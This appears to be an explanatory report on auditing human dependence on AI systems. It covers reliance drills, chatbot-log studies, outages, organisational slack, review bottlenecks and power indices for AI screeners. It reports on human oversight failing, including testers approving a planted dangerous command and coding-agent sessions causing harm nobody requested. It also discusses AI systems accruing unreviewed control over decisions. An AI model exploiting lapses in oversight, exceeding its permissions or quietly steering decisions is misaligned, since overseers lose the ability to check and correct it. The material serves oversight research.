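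In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues ran such a comparison with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, some with a tutor version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some with neither. The ordinary version raised practice scores by 48 percent and the tutor version by 127 percent. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the tutor version did about as well as those who had practised without AI. A tool that helps more during practice therefore does not necessarily leave students less able to work without it.

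Programmers learning something new showed a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the assisted group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent. The assisted group was not significantly faster at the tasks. The quiz came soon after a single short session, so the study did not measure the effects of months of assisted work.

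*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies on their own than doctors who trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so one gifted trainee could have changed the result.

### Reliance drills

Whether staff notice the system's errors is a separate question from what they can do without it. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose planting errors to test whether people notice them, much as companies send their own staff fake scam emails. They define over-reliance as trying to follow AI advice on a problem one would solve better alone. In one example, they instruct a language model to give a convincing false answer to a question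 about heart sounds that it normally gets right. A student who accepts the answer fails the drill.

Their procedure has five steps:

1. Decide what kind of error to plant. It should be too subtle to be a joke and serious enough to matter. Where nobody can say how bad an error has to be, investigators can plant several of varying severity.
2. Assess the risk. An unannounced drill during ordinary work is realistic but could do harm, so staff may need a way to suspend drills in an emergency. For nuclear command and control, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a training environment.
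3. Run the drill. In their example of doctors who approve AI-drafted emails to patients, about one email in a thousand contains a planted error, and the email system can block the doctor from sending anything while the drill lasts.
4. Look for harm afterwards. This includes any bad advice that got through, and also anxiety among staff who feel that someone may trick them at any moment.
5. Correct over-reliance, starting with a warning and going on to training. If failures are widespread, the organisation can redesign the work or remove the AI.

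Drills can also make staff so suspicious that they reject good advice, or lead them to use outside AI tools that nobody monitors. Hunter and colleagues therefore recommend a debriefing after each drill.

The catch rate is also hard to estimate from so few planted errors. At one planted error per thousand orders, the purchasing agent would produce five a month. If the buyers caught four of them, the true catch rate could be anywhere from under 30 percent to over 99. After a year, with 48 caught out of 60, the range would narrow to roughly 68 to 88 percent, which is enough to judge the office but not each of its three buyers. More frequent drills would narrow the range sooner, but they would give busy buyers more false orders to deal with, and the buyers might learn to expect them.

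Buyers may miss a planted error that they would also have made without the agent. If they miss 12 of 60 planted errors, but would have made the same mistake in 5 of those 12 cases when choosing the product themselves, only 7 of the misses count as over-reliance. To find out how many mistakes buyers would have made anyway, the auditor has to give similar cases to buyers without the agent's suggestion. A buyer who catches every planted error may still depend on the agent, for example because placing one order by hand would take an hour.

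Hunter and colleagues designed but did not run a trial of the method. About 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. A third of the students would work without AI, a third with it, and a third with it plus one or two planted errors and feedback on how they handled them. If the last group followed bad advice less often on the remaining questions without scoring lower overall, the drills would have reduced over-reliance without making people too suspicious.

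### What people write to a chatbot

Researchers can learn more from logs when they look at what people write as well as how often they write. The largest attempt so far is *Who's in Charge?*, which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published in January 2026. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One language model screened out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one rated the rest, so the researchers did not have to read them.

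The ratings cover three ways a conversation could disempower users: by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their value judgments, or taking over actions that ought to express their values. They also cover four conditions that might make this more likely, which are treating the AI as an authority, attachment, vulnerability, and reliance. Each has four levels, which for reliance are roughly as follows.

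| Level | Signs of reliance in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | AI is one tool among many, and the user gets by without it |
| Mild | Habitual checking, or discomfort without the AI, but the user still functions normally |
| Moderate | Difficulty functioning without it, and distress when it is unavailable |
| Severe | The user cannot function without it |

Severe cases were rare. Distortion of reality, the most common of the three kinds of disempowerment potential, reached the severe level in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, even that small share would be 76,000 conversations. Severe vulnerability was more common, at about one in 300 conversations.

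In conversations with moderate or severe reliance, people said they couldn't decide anything alone, worried about message limits, and asked whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter seemed to have no other support left. Conversations with more signs of reliance had more disempowerment potential.

The figures by topic give another reason not to measure dependence by counting usage. About 40 percent of conversations were about software development, but fewer than 1 percent of those had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

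Sharma's team tracked change over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more frequent, rising sharply around June 2025. A shift towards riskier topics explains only part of this, since the rates also rose within those topics. New Claude models came out around then, but the increase was gradual, and the researchers do not attribute it to any one cause. Users may have become more willing to confide. The people who leave ratings may also have changed, because as models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people complain about them and troubled conversations become a larger share of those rated.

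The conversations that worried the researchers, those with moderate or severe potential, received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average, however, for conversations in which users had evidently acted on the AI's words or judgments against their own values, often with regret. A satisfaction survey could therefore miss a problem until people come to regret it, and a company that trained its models on such ratings might make the problem worse.

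The method cannot follow one person over time, and it relies on what people happen to mention. Someone who could not work without Claude but only ever asked it to fix spreadsheets would probably be rated "none". The ratings are also approximate. Over 95 percent fell within one level of a human rater's on a four-level scale, but this standard counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe".

Trials can address cause and effect more directly. Phang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-Being on ChatGPT*, followed close to 1,000 people for 28 days and found that very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavy use may have caused the dependence or resulted from it. *Who's in Charge?* cites two further randomised trials of sustained use, and neither found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being.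 That doesn't show that users became dependent, because a trial would have to take the chatbot away at the end to measure dependence.

### Outages and withdrawn models

An outage can serve as an unplanned experiment in removing the system. People can't rehearse for it, as they could for a planned test, and if it affects only some sites, the others provide a baseline.

A short outage can easily make dependence look larger or smaller than it is. During the purchasing agent's two-day fault, the buyers placed only 50 of the 500 orders the hospitals needed. If the agent cleared the other 450 by the end of the week and no ward went short, the group lost little. But a longer outage would do disproportionately more harm. The hospitals hold nine days of stock, and hand ordering covers a tenth of what they use, so the shelves would be empty after about ten days, not counting deliveries already on the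 way. Before the hospitals had the agent, the buyers could have kept them supplied indefinitely. An auditor who measured only the first two days would see a backlog in the purchasing office but no shortages on the wards.

Staff may also wait for the system to come back. If a programmer takes a long lunch while the coding assistant is down, her output falls to zero, but this doesn't show that she can't write code without it. The auditor has to ask what people attempted as well as what they finished.

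The best-known withdrawal of a model came in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some of them describing the loss of a friend or confidant, and within days OpenAI gave paying customers the old model back. These users had an immediate replacement that was more capable for most tasks, so a test of their work might have found no loss. They missed GPT-4o's particular manner, or a way of working they had built around it. The episode is good evidence that such attachment exists and can change a company's decision, but it is a poor guide to how common the attachment is, because people who didn't mind the change had no reason to post about it.

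### When dependence is harmless

How much people would lose if a system were withdrawn does not by itself measure harm. A hospital depends far more on electricity than on any purchasing agent, and nobody proposes that surgeons work without electricity. *Who's in Charge?* argues that a person who can no longer steer by the stars but has a satellite receiver has lost a skill without being disempowered. According to the paper, the loss matters when people need the skill to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values.

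The alternatives available to an organisation strongly affect how much it depends on an AI system. Hospitals have generators for power cuts, and drivers can follow road signs if their navigation fails. The purchasing group would have little to fear if a neighbouring group's buyers had agreed to take over its orders within a day. A second AI agent would be a weaker substitute if it ran on the same underlying model and failed at the same time.

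The stakes matter as much. The same shortfall of 225 orders is a nuisance if the orders are for office chairs and dangerous if they are for infusion sets. The stakes also depend on timing, since a skill that people need once a decade, in an emergency, may be worth maintaining even though it looks useless in most years.

Consent is harder to establish. A hospital board has made a choice if it read an estimate of the loss and accepted it, but not if it merely stopped replacing buyers, even if the outcome is the same. User satisfaction doesn't establish consent either, since people gave high ratings to conversations that could disempower them. Competition can also make consent meaningless. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that firms that decline to rely on AI will fall behind those that do. Like Boudreaux, they expect fading skills and rising costs to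 make AI hard to remove, until switching it off resembles shutting down a power grid. They offer no data for this forecast. Unlike a power grid, whose customers decide what to do with the electricity, an AI system may be making the decisions itself.

### A withdrawal test for the purchasing team

If the hospital group wanted to know more than it learned from its two-day fault, it could switch the agent off for ten working days, but only for gloves and dressings, which account for 40 of the 250 daily orders. Beforehand, the group would stock an extra two weeks' supply of those goods and agree to switch the agent back on if any item fell below three days' stock.

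Switching the agent off for several days in a row is better here than switching it off on alternate days, because orders can be postponed. A buyer who knew the agent would be back in the morning might leave it the awkward cases. The Polish centres could switch AI on and off by date because a patient on the table can't wait until the AI is back on.

The auditor would record how many orders each buyer placed, along with errors, prices and delays, and compare these with records from before the agent was introduced. Buyers might turn to a public chatbot for help. The auditor should allow this if the chatbot would also be available in a real outage, and should note how much the buyers used it.

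Suppose the three remaining buyers place 25 orders on the first day and 34 on the last, compared with 250 when the group had fourteen buyers. Each buyer used to place about 18 orders, so three working at the old speed would place about 54. Of the 225 orders missing on the first day, about 196 are missing because the group has fewer buyers, and only 29 because the remaining buyers are slower. By the last day, practice has recovered nine of those 29. Refresher courses could recover at most the other 20, and the group would have to make up the other 196 by hiring or by an agreement with someone who still has buyers.

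The test would also give the buyers ten days of practice, so the results would probably improve if a group repeated it every quarter. The group could not assume that an office that had never switched its agent off would do as well.

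## How can one tell whether slack is being used up?

Switching the agent off shows what the buyers can still do alone. But the group can lose slack, such as the stock on its shelves, even while the agent is running well. The loss matters only when something goes wrong, so the auditor has to measure slack before anyone needs it.

### Slack in organisation theory and safety research

Richard Cyert and James March introduced the idea of organizational slack in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They saw a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, suppliers and shareholders, each of whom needs some payment to stay. Slack is whatever the firm has beyond those payments. According to conventional economic theory, competition should leave none. Suzuki (2013), in *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning*, recounts why Cyert and March thought slack was useful. In good years it absorbs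 the surplus, so that people don't come to expect too much, and in bad years it provides "a pool of emergency resources".

Slack has proved difficult to measure. According to *On the Measurement of Organizational Slack* (1981), writers usually discussed slack without trying to measure it. That paper proposed its own measures, including one based on financial data, and *Modeling Organizational Slack* tested a model on the accounts of 30 computer firms. Accounts can show spare cash but not whether a reviewer has a free hour. Friedberg points to another difficulty in *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management*, where he describes slack as partly hidden reserves that help people escape management's constraints. Staff have good reason not to tell an auditor about spare time if they expect managers to cut it.

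Safety researchers came to the subject by studying accidents. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued in 1997 that people at work have to stay within three limits: the business must not go broke, the workload must be bearable, and the work must be safe. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for ways to save effort, and both can move the work closer to the safety limit. Each step makes sense to the person taking it. The purchasing agent's small, frequent orders are an example, since each saves a little storage.

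David Woods, a founder of resilience engineering, uses the term "graceful extensibility" for the ability to stretch further when events go beyond what people planned for. An organisation can perform well every day with hardly any of it left. Woods also describes a "law of stretched systems": when a new technology frees capacity, people soon use it to do more or work faster. If he is right, an auditor who finds spare hours just after an AI system arrives should check again a year later.

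*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws on Rasmussen's work in a framework for human oversight of AI. It lists reviewers' time and resources among the factors that affect whether oversight works, and warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. For example, a reviewer with 200 orders to approve before lunch is responsible for catching harmful ones but doesn't have time to check each order properly.

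### Six kinds of slack

Each kind of slack needs its own indicator. For each kind, the last column of the table gives a figure that is easier to collect than the indicator but could stay the same while the slack disappears.

| Kind of slack | Indicator | Easier figure that can hide a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer hours | Hours that reviewers have free in their busiest week | Number of reviewers |
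| Response time | The wait that one urgent query in twenty exceeds | Mean wait |
| Spare staff | Trained people who could be away tomorrow before work went undone | Headcount |
| Budget | Money a manager could spend this week without further approval | Annual budget |
| Stock | Days until the scarcest essential item runs out | Mean days of stock |
| Time before a decision binds | Hours in which someone can cancel at no cost | Delivery time |

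For example, the hospitals' nine days of stock could be an average of 16 days of gloves and 2 days of infusion sets.

A fast system is likely to shorten the time before a decision binds, and auditors could easily overlook this. Suppose suppliers used to send goods out the next morning and the agent has now arranged same-day dispatch. Goods arrive sooner, but a buyer who realises that evening that she approved the wrong catheter can no longer stop the shipment. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) make a similar argument about whole societies in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*. They expect advanced AI to compress timescales and so remove the margin of error that has let people live with inconsistent values and rules, but they do not measure that margin.

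One kind of slack can partly replace another. A hospital with plenty of stock can manage with slow buyers, and one whose supplier delivers overnight can manage with little stock, so a fall in a single indicator may be a sensible saving. But one surprise can draw on several kinds of slack at once. When the agent fails, the hospitals need enough stock to last until new orders arrive, buyers to place those orders, and money for a courier. The auditor should therefore pick a plausible surprise and check every kind of slack it would use up.

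### Why averages hide the loss

Suppose the group has a small team check the agent's riskier orders, such as those that go to a new supplier or exceed a price limit. The team can review 50 orders a day. In a simple queue,

mean delay = 1 / (capacity − inflow)

with capacity and inflow in orders per day. The result is in working days and runs from an order's arrival to the end of its review.

| Orders arriving per day | Capacity in use | Mean delay (days) | Mean number of orders waiting or under review | Orders delayed more than a day |
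|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 0.1 | 4 | Almost none |
| 48 | 96% | 0.5 | 24 | 14% |
| 49.5 | 99% | 2 | 99 | 61% |

The first eight extra orders add 0.4 days to the mean delay, and the next one and a half add another 1.5 days. During that second increase, the share of capacity in use rises from 96 to 99 percent, which might please a manager who watched only that figure. But if suppliers charge for cancellations after one day, the team would be reading most orders too late to cancel them for free. The team could clear a surge of 20 extra orders in about two days at the lowest inflow, but would need about 40 days at the highest. Such slow recovery can also be a warning sign of a tipping point.

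Averaging across teams hides even more. If one team receives 40 orders a day and another 49.5, their mean inflow is 44.75, for which the formula gives a delay of 0.19 days. The actual mean delay across all their orders is 1.15 days.

At an inflow of 50 or more, the backlog keeps growing. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) believes academic peer review is approaching this state, because one author with an AI system can produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle. His paper is an opinion piece and doesn't count manuscripts. He proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the prose, which would save them time.

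The formula assumes that orders arrive at random and independently of one another, that nobody withdraws an order from the queue, and that the team works like a single reviewer who takes orders in turn. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Some of these assumptions matter little. Two reviewers who each handle 25 orders a day would produce delays of 0.11, 0.51 and 2.01 days. If every review took the same time, the delays would be 0.06, 0.26 and 1.01 days, about half as long but rising just as steeply.

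The formula also holds only if inflow stays constant long enough for the queue to reach its long-run average length. At 49.5 orders a day this takes many months, so in the first month after inflow rises to that level, the auditor would measure a delay well below two days.

Reviewers may also speed up when the queue grows, which the formula doesn't allow for. Suppose the team has 450 minutes a day for reviews and spends 9 minutes on each order. If the agent starts sending 90 orders a day and the team cuts each review to 4.5 minutes, capacity rises to 100 orders a day and the mean delay is still 0.1 days, even though each order gets half the attention. To detect this, an auditor has to record how long reviews take and how many errors they catch.

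### Do people still check what they approve?

The best evidence comes from programming, where agents ask for permission often enough for researchers to count the answers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including its coding agent Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent.

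Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They stopped it in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. The longest turns also became longer. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By early January, that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes, though it later fell somewhat. The median stayed near 45 seconds throughout, so a report on the typical turn would not have shown the change.

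Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the same figures could also come from users who have stopped watching and step in only when something visibly breaks. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. And because the comparison covers people who had signed up since September, anyone with 750 sessions was an unusually heavy user and may have differed from the others from the start.

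People were also less involved in harder tasks. On the service through which other companies use Anthropic's models, 87 percent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on the most complex. Checking every step takes longer when a task has more steps.

In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. Users refuse when a question seems worth reading, and they reject 39 percent of Claude's plans. But 62 percent of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

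To find out whether people were reading permission prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor run a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. About 17 percent refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

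The company was arguing for its own automated reviewer, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands and was about to become the default for many customers. The testers caught only 6 commands that the reviewer missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6 percent.

The test was also staged. The testers were working on somebody else's project and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer whose own database was at risk. On the other hand, engineers at work don't usually think anyone is testing them. The drop from 17 to 5 percent is what one would expect if each prompt used up some of a person's attention, though testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. But fatigue can't be the main problem, because even fresh testers missed five out of six dangerous commands.

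The purchasing group could run a similar test by spreading a reliance drill's planted errors across the day. If reviewers caught eight in ten before lunch and four in ten after, they would be running out of attention by the afternoon. If they caught one in ten all day, more time might not help, and the group would need to change what it asks them to check.

### A company that doubled its output

The fullest record of an organisation producing work faster than its reviewers can check it comes from a mid-sized software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double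 each engineer's merged pull requests within twelve months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline.

Because more people were also contributing, the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. Combining the growth in pull requests with the study's percentages gives a rough picture of how the company coped.

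| Pull requests, for every 100 in early 2025 | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

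The delays behaved much as the queue calculation would suggest. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took more than about 66 hours, and then the figure improved. For those that received a commented human review, the same threshold rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. Human review remained slower than before, and the overall figure recovered because the company sent fewer pull requests through it.

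Yet the usual measures of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature.

The company probably used up spare review capacity, since the load on each reviewer doubled and most of the extra approvals came without comment. Some of the capacity also came from developers' own time. Activity outside their normal hours rose from 7 to 11 percent of the total. This overstates any rise in working hours, because every extra pull request adds another timestamp.

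It is less clear whether the company lost anything it needed. Many of the old reviews may have added little, and the automated reviewers may catch what matters. But the merge rate is a weak test of this because the company also made it easier to get a change approved, and a count of reversals over a few months misses defects that nobody has found yet. In their study, He and colleagues report no sudden drop in quality but can't rule out some loss. They also regard this company, which put no limit on spending for AI tools, as an unusually favourable case for gains in output.

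Neither measure shows how the company would cope with a surprise. Suppose someone discovered that the automated reviewers had been overlooking a serious security flaw, and engineers had to read a month of changes that no person had reviewed. In early 2025, they would have had to read 11 pull requests for every 100 the company handled. By April 2026, they would have had to read 99, with only 50% more reviewers. The company could estimate how long this would take by having people review a random sample.

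### Is slack just waste?

Much of management theory treats slack as something to remove. According to Suzuki, agency theorists (economists who study conflicts between managers and shareholders) see slack as a sign of inefficiency and think managers spend it on nice offices and needless acquisitions. Governments have often agreed. *Slack in public administration* notes that many techniques of the new public management, a movement to run public services more like businesses, are meant to reduce slack. A hospital board that shared this view would count the fall from 24 to 9 days of stock as a success.

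*The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing 'Tough' Environments* (Bradley and colleagues, 2010) reports mixed results on whether slack helps or harms firms' performance. Other researchers have partly reconciled these results by fitting a curve. But the studies of innovation and risk-taking that Suzuki reviews disagree about the curve's direction. Some find that a moderate amount of slack is best, and at least one finds the opposite.

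A hospital group can learn more by asking which disruption it wants to be able to withstand. If its main supplier failed and another could deliver within a week, nine days of every essential item would be enough, and most of the old 24 days would have been waste. But if a replacement took three weeks, nine days of stock would leave the wards without supplies for twelve days.

Automation can create slack as well as consume it. An automated reviewer spares people many dull questions and may review better than they do. Cursor, which makes a rival to Claude Code, says that its automatic review mode interrupts the user at all in only about 7 percent of chats. In real Claude Code sessions that a safety filter had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 2.4 percent of those with automated review and 6.3 percent of those with manual approval. Users chose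 their own mode, however, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The freed capacity often goes into more work, as Woods's law predicts. Anthropic says business customers who use the automated reviewer submit about 25 percent more pull requests. This helps the people who write the code, but their colleagues may have to review the extra changes. A team that can review 50 items a day and receives 40 would have no spare capacity after a 25 percent increase.

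An auditor must therefore find out who holds the freed capacity and whether anyone could call on it in an emergency. The hospital group's agent freed about 400 hours of work a week, because eleven of the fourteen buyers left and nobody replaced them. If the finance department put their salaries into a reserve, the group has more of what Suzuki calls unabsorbed slack, money it can use for anything. But even with that money, the group can't find a buyer by tomorrow morning who knows the catheter range. If the group spent the savings on a scanner, it may have made a good purchase, but the savings are no longer slack.

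The group could instead have kept four of the eleven in other jobs. They would have cost more than the reserve, since the group would have paid them every month, but they could have gone back to purchasing on the day the agent failed. If they had stayed in practice, they could have placed about 72 orders a day on top of the 25 that the other three managed.

The auditor can test such an arrangement without switching the agent off. One morning, without warning, the group asks for help with 50 extra orders that need checking by evening, and the auditor records who comes, how quickly, and what other work stops. The four former buyers could provide 30 hours that day if they were all free. If two are away on a course and a third has to finish the payroll, the group gets seven and a half. The test takes staff time, but without it the group would count on four times as much help as it can get.

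## How can one tell whether an AI system controls a bottleneck?

Borrowed buyers can help clear a backlog of orders, but they can't order from a new supplier until the agent has added that supplier to the approved list, so this step is a bottleneck. An auditor needs to know which other steps are bottlenecks and who decides what gets through them.

### Three holders of control

Suppose a small manufacturer applies to sell gloves to the hospital group, and the agent turns it down. The agent made that decision, but the hospital group gave it the job and could overrule it. The company that supplies the agent also has some control, since it could change such decisions for all its customers with one software update. The supplier could also double its price or go out of business.

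These cases need different remedies, even though people may describe all of them as "the AI controls the list". If the agent has too much say, the group can cut its permissions. If managers have stopped looking at what the agent rejects, the board has to take that up with the managers. If the supplier has too much say, the group needs a better contract or a second supplier.

An auditor can tell whether the group, the agent or the supplier is in control by asking what each could change tomorrow without anyone else's consent. If the purchasing director reads every rejection and reverses one in ten, the group is in control and the agent is only assisting her. If nobody reads the rejections, the agent controls the list in practice, even though the group could take back control. If the group can't refuse an update or switch to another product, the supplier has much of the control.

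A system can also be at a bottleneck without controlling it. The hospitals' payroll program handles every salary, and staff would soon notice if it stopped, but it doesn't decide how much they are paid. The purchasing agent has discretion because it weighs price, quality and delivery times, which different people would weigh differently.

### Finding the bottlenecks

To find bottlenecks, the auditor can draw the work as a network, with a node for each step and an arrow to each step that can follow it. A node is a bottleneck if removing it cuts every path to the outcome. If there are only a dozen steps, the auditor can cross out each step by itself and check whether any path is left. This definition comes from graph theory and was not designed for monitoring AI.

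A new supplier has to apply, pass vetting and get onto the list before it can receive an order. Only the agent does the vetting, so crossing it out leaves no path. Orders to existing suppliers can go through the agent or the three buyers, so the agent is not a bottleneck there by the strict definition. But the buyers can handle only 25 of the 250 daily orders. A graded measure takes this into account:

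loss = 1 − F₋ᵥ / F

F is how much normally gets through in a day, and F₋ᵥ is how much would get through without node v. The loss is 1 for vetting and 0.9 for ordering.

The network should include only the paths that people could open in time. If the old vetting committee needs three weeks to reassemble, it is a good substitute for an annual review of suppliers, but it can't help a ward with nine days of stock. The network should also include whatever the steps rely on. If two purchasing agents run on the same language model, removing that model from the network cuts both paths, which would look independent if the model were left out.

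For each step where the agent is involved, the auditor should record four things.

| | Vetting new suppliers | Placing orders |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions the agent holds | Add and remove names without approval | Spend within the budget |
| Share of the work that goes through the agent | All | Nearly all |
| Substitutes | The old committee | Three buyers, for 25 orders a day |
| Time to replace the agent | Three weeks | A year or more |

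Permissions should be recorded separately because they can grow without any change in the daily work. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish an AI system's affordances (the ways it can affect the world) from its permissions (its authorisation to use them). A connection to the supplier database is an affordance, and being allowed to delete names from it is a permission. They recommend the security principle of least privilege, which limits a system to the permissions it needs for its task. An auditor can compare the permissions the agent holds with those it has used in the past three months, and ask who granted the unused ones and why.

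Combining these records into one number can be misleading. Shu and Wei propose a "control mass" for each node, which multiplies the number of decisions it makes in a given time by their average impact, the number of places they take effect, and the share that take effect without anyone outside having a real chance to reverse them. That share is useful by itself, since it distinguishes an agent that advises from one that decides. But suppose the agent places 250 orders a day worth $400 each, every order affects one hospital, and 97 percent go through without review. Its control mass for ordering is 97,000. If it also vets one supplier every five days, each worth $20,000 and affecting all six hospitals, with no review, its control mass for vetting is 24,000. Ordering scores four times as high, even though vetting is the step with no alternative. The formula leaves out substitutes, and nobody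 has tested it on a real organisation.

Shu and Wei would also bar AI systems from making irreversible decisions and from directly controlling critical resources. They would limit how fast a system can expand its own authority without outside approval. That limit would not have stopped the agent from taking over the supplier list, because the committee approved the change.

### RAND's model

The network shows which steps matter, but many of these steps are decisions that several people make together. Moon and Boudreaux model such decisions with social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. In their model, a decisive coalition is a group of decision-makers whose agreement is enough to settle an outcome. It is minimal if it would no longer be decisive after losing any one member.

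They propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to those. They also describe three pathways by which AI can reduce human agency. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people take part in the decision. In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems join the groups that decide. In *AI agenda control*, an AI system has no vote but shapes which proposals reach the people who vote.

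In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that a monitor ask how far an institution still is from that state.

### Five managers and a screener

Suppose five managers in the hospital group decide by majority which new equipment to buy. Any three of them can settle the matter, so there are 10 minimal decisive coalitions. Including the groups of four and five, there are 16 decisive coalitions in total.

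The Shapley-Shubik power index, from voting theory, measures how much each manager's vote matters. Suppose the managers join a coalition one at a time. The pivot is the manager whose arrival gives the coalition enough votes to win. A manager's index is the share of all possible orders in which that manager is the pivot. The five managers can join in 120 orders, and each is the pivot in 24 of them, so each has an index of 0.2.

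Now the group adds an AI screener, which reads all the proposals and refers the promising ones to the managers. The managers still decide by majority, but only on the proposals they receive. A decisive coalition therefore needs the screener and at least three managers. The six members can arrive in 720 orders, and the screener is the pivot in half of them, when it comes fourth, fifth or sixth and so follows at least three managers. Its index is therefore 0.5, and the five managers share the rest, with 0.1 each. Each manager's power has halved, although the managers' voting rule has not changed.

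The table compares this with other changes the group might make.

| Arrangement | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Minimal coalitions with no AI | Total index of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five managers, majority vote | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Two managers leave, three decide by majority | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| AI agents take two of the five seats | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Five managers and the screener | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
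| The same, but four managers can overrule the screener | 15 | 4 | 5 | 0.17 |
| The screener decides alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The original committee and the one with a screener both have 10 minimal coalitions, each containing three people, so an auditor who counted only the coalitions or the people in them would see no difference. Listing the members of each coalition would reveal it, because all 10 consist only of people in the original committee and none do once the screener is added.

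Two AI agents with seats on the committee have a combined index of 0.4 if they vote independently. If they run on the same model and always vote alike, they act as one member with two votes, and that member's index is 0.5. An auditor should therefore check how often AI members disagree with each other.

The screener loses most of its power if four managers can call up a proposal it has held back. Any four of the six members can then pass a proposal, so the screener has no more power than any one manager. If three managers could call up a proposal, the screener's index would be zero. But the managers can use this right only if they can find out what the screener has held back.

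### What the model establishes

The results on coalitions follow from logic, so they hold for any committee whose rules are known. They show that people can lose power over a decision while the voting rule stays the same. Finding out how often or how fast this happens would require records from real institutions.

The end state also need not involve AI. If the five managers could act only unanimously, the only minimal coalition would be all five of them, and it would be decisive for every choice. This fits the description of the end state, but nobody would say the managers had lost control. An auditor therefore has to check who belongs to the last coalition as well as how many coalitions are left.

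Counting coalitions also doesn't show that the end state is irreversible. That claim needs other support, and Boudreaux gave plausible reasons for it in the RAND interview, such as lost skills and the cost of removing AI. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would test both reasons.

Applying the model also requires knowing which groups are decisive, and in a real office the written rules may be a poor guide. For example, a manager who approves everything the screener refers still belongs to every decisive group on paper. In the interview with RAND, Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override the AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether the AI handles one task or many. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how a new AI model would affect human decision-making.

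The override rate is the easiest of these to collect. But like the approval rate for permission prompts, it can't show by itself whether people are paying attention, and the managers can't override rejections they never see.

The power index has the opposite weakness. It treats every order of arrival as equally likely, so the screener scores 0.5 whether it rejects half the proposals or none of them. The index measures what the rules allow the screener to do, so the auditor needs other evidence to find out what the screener actually does.

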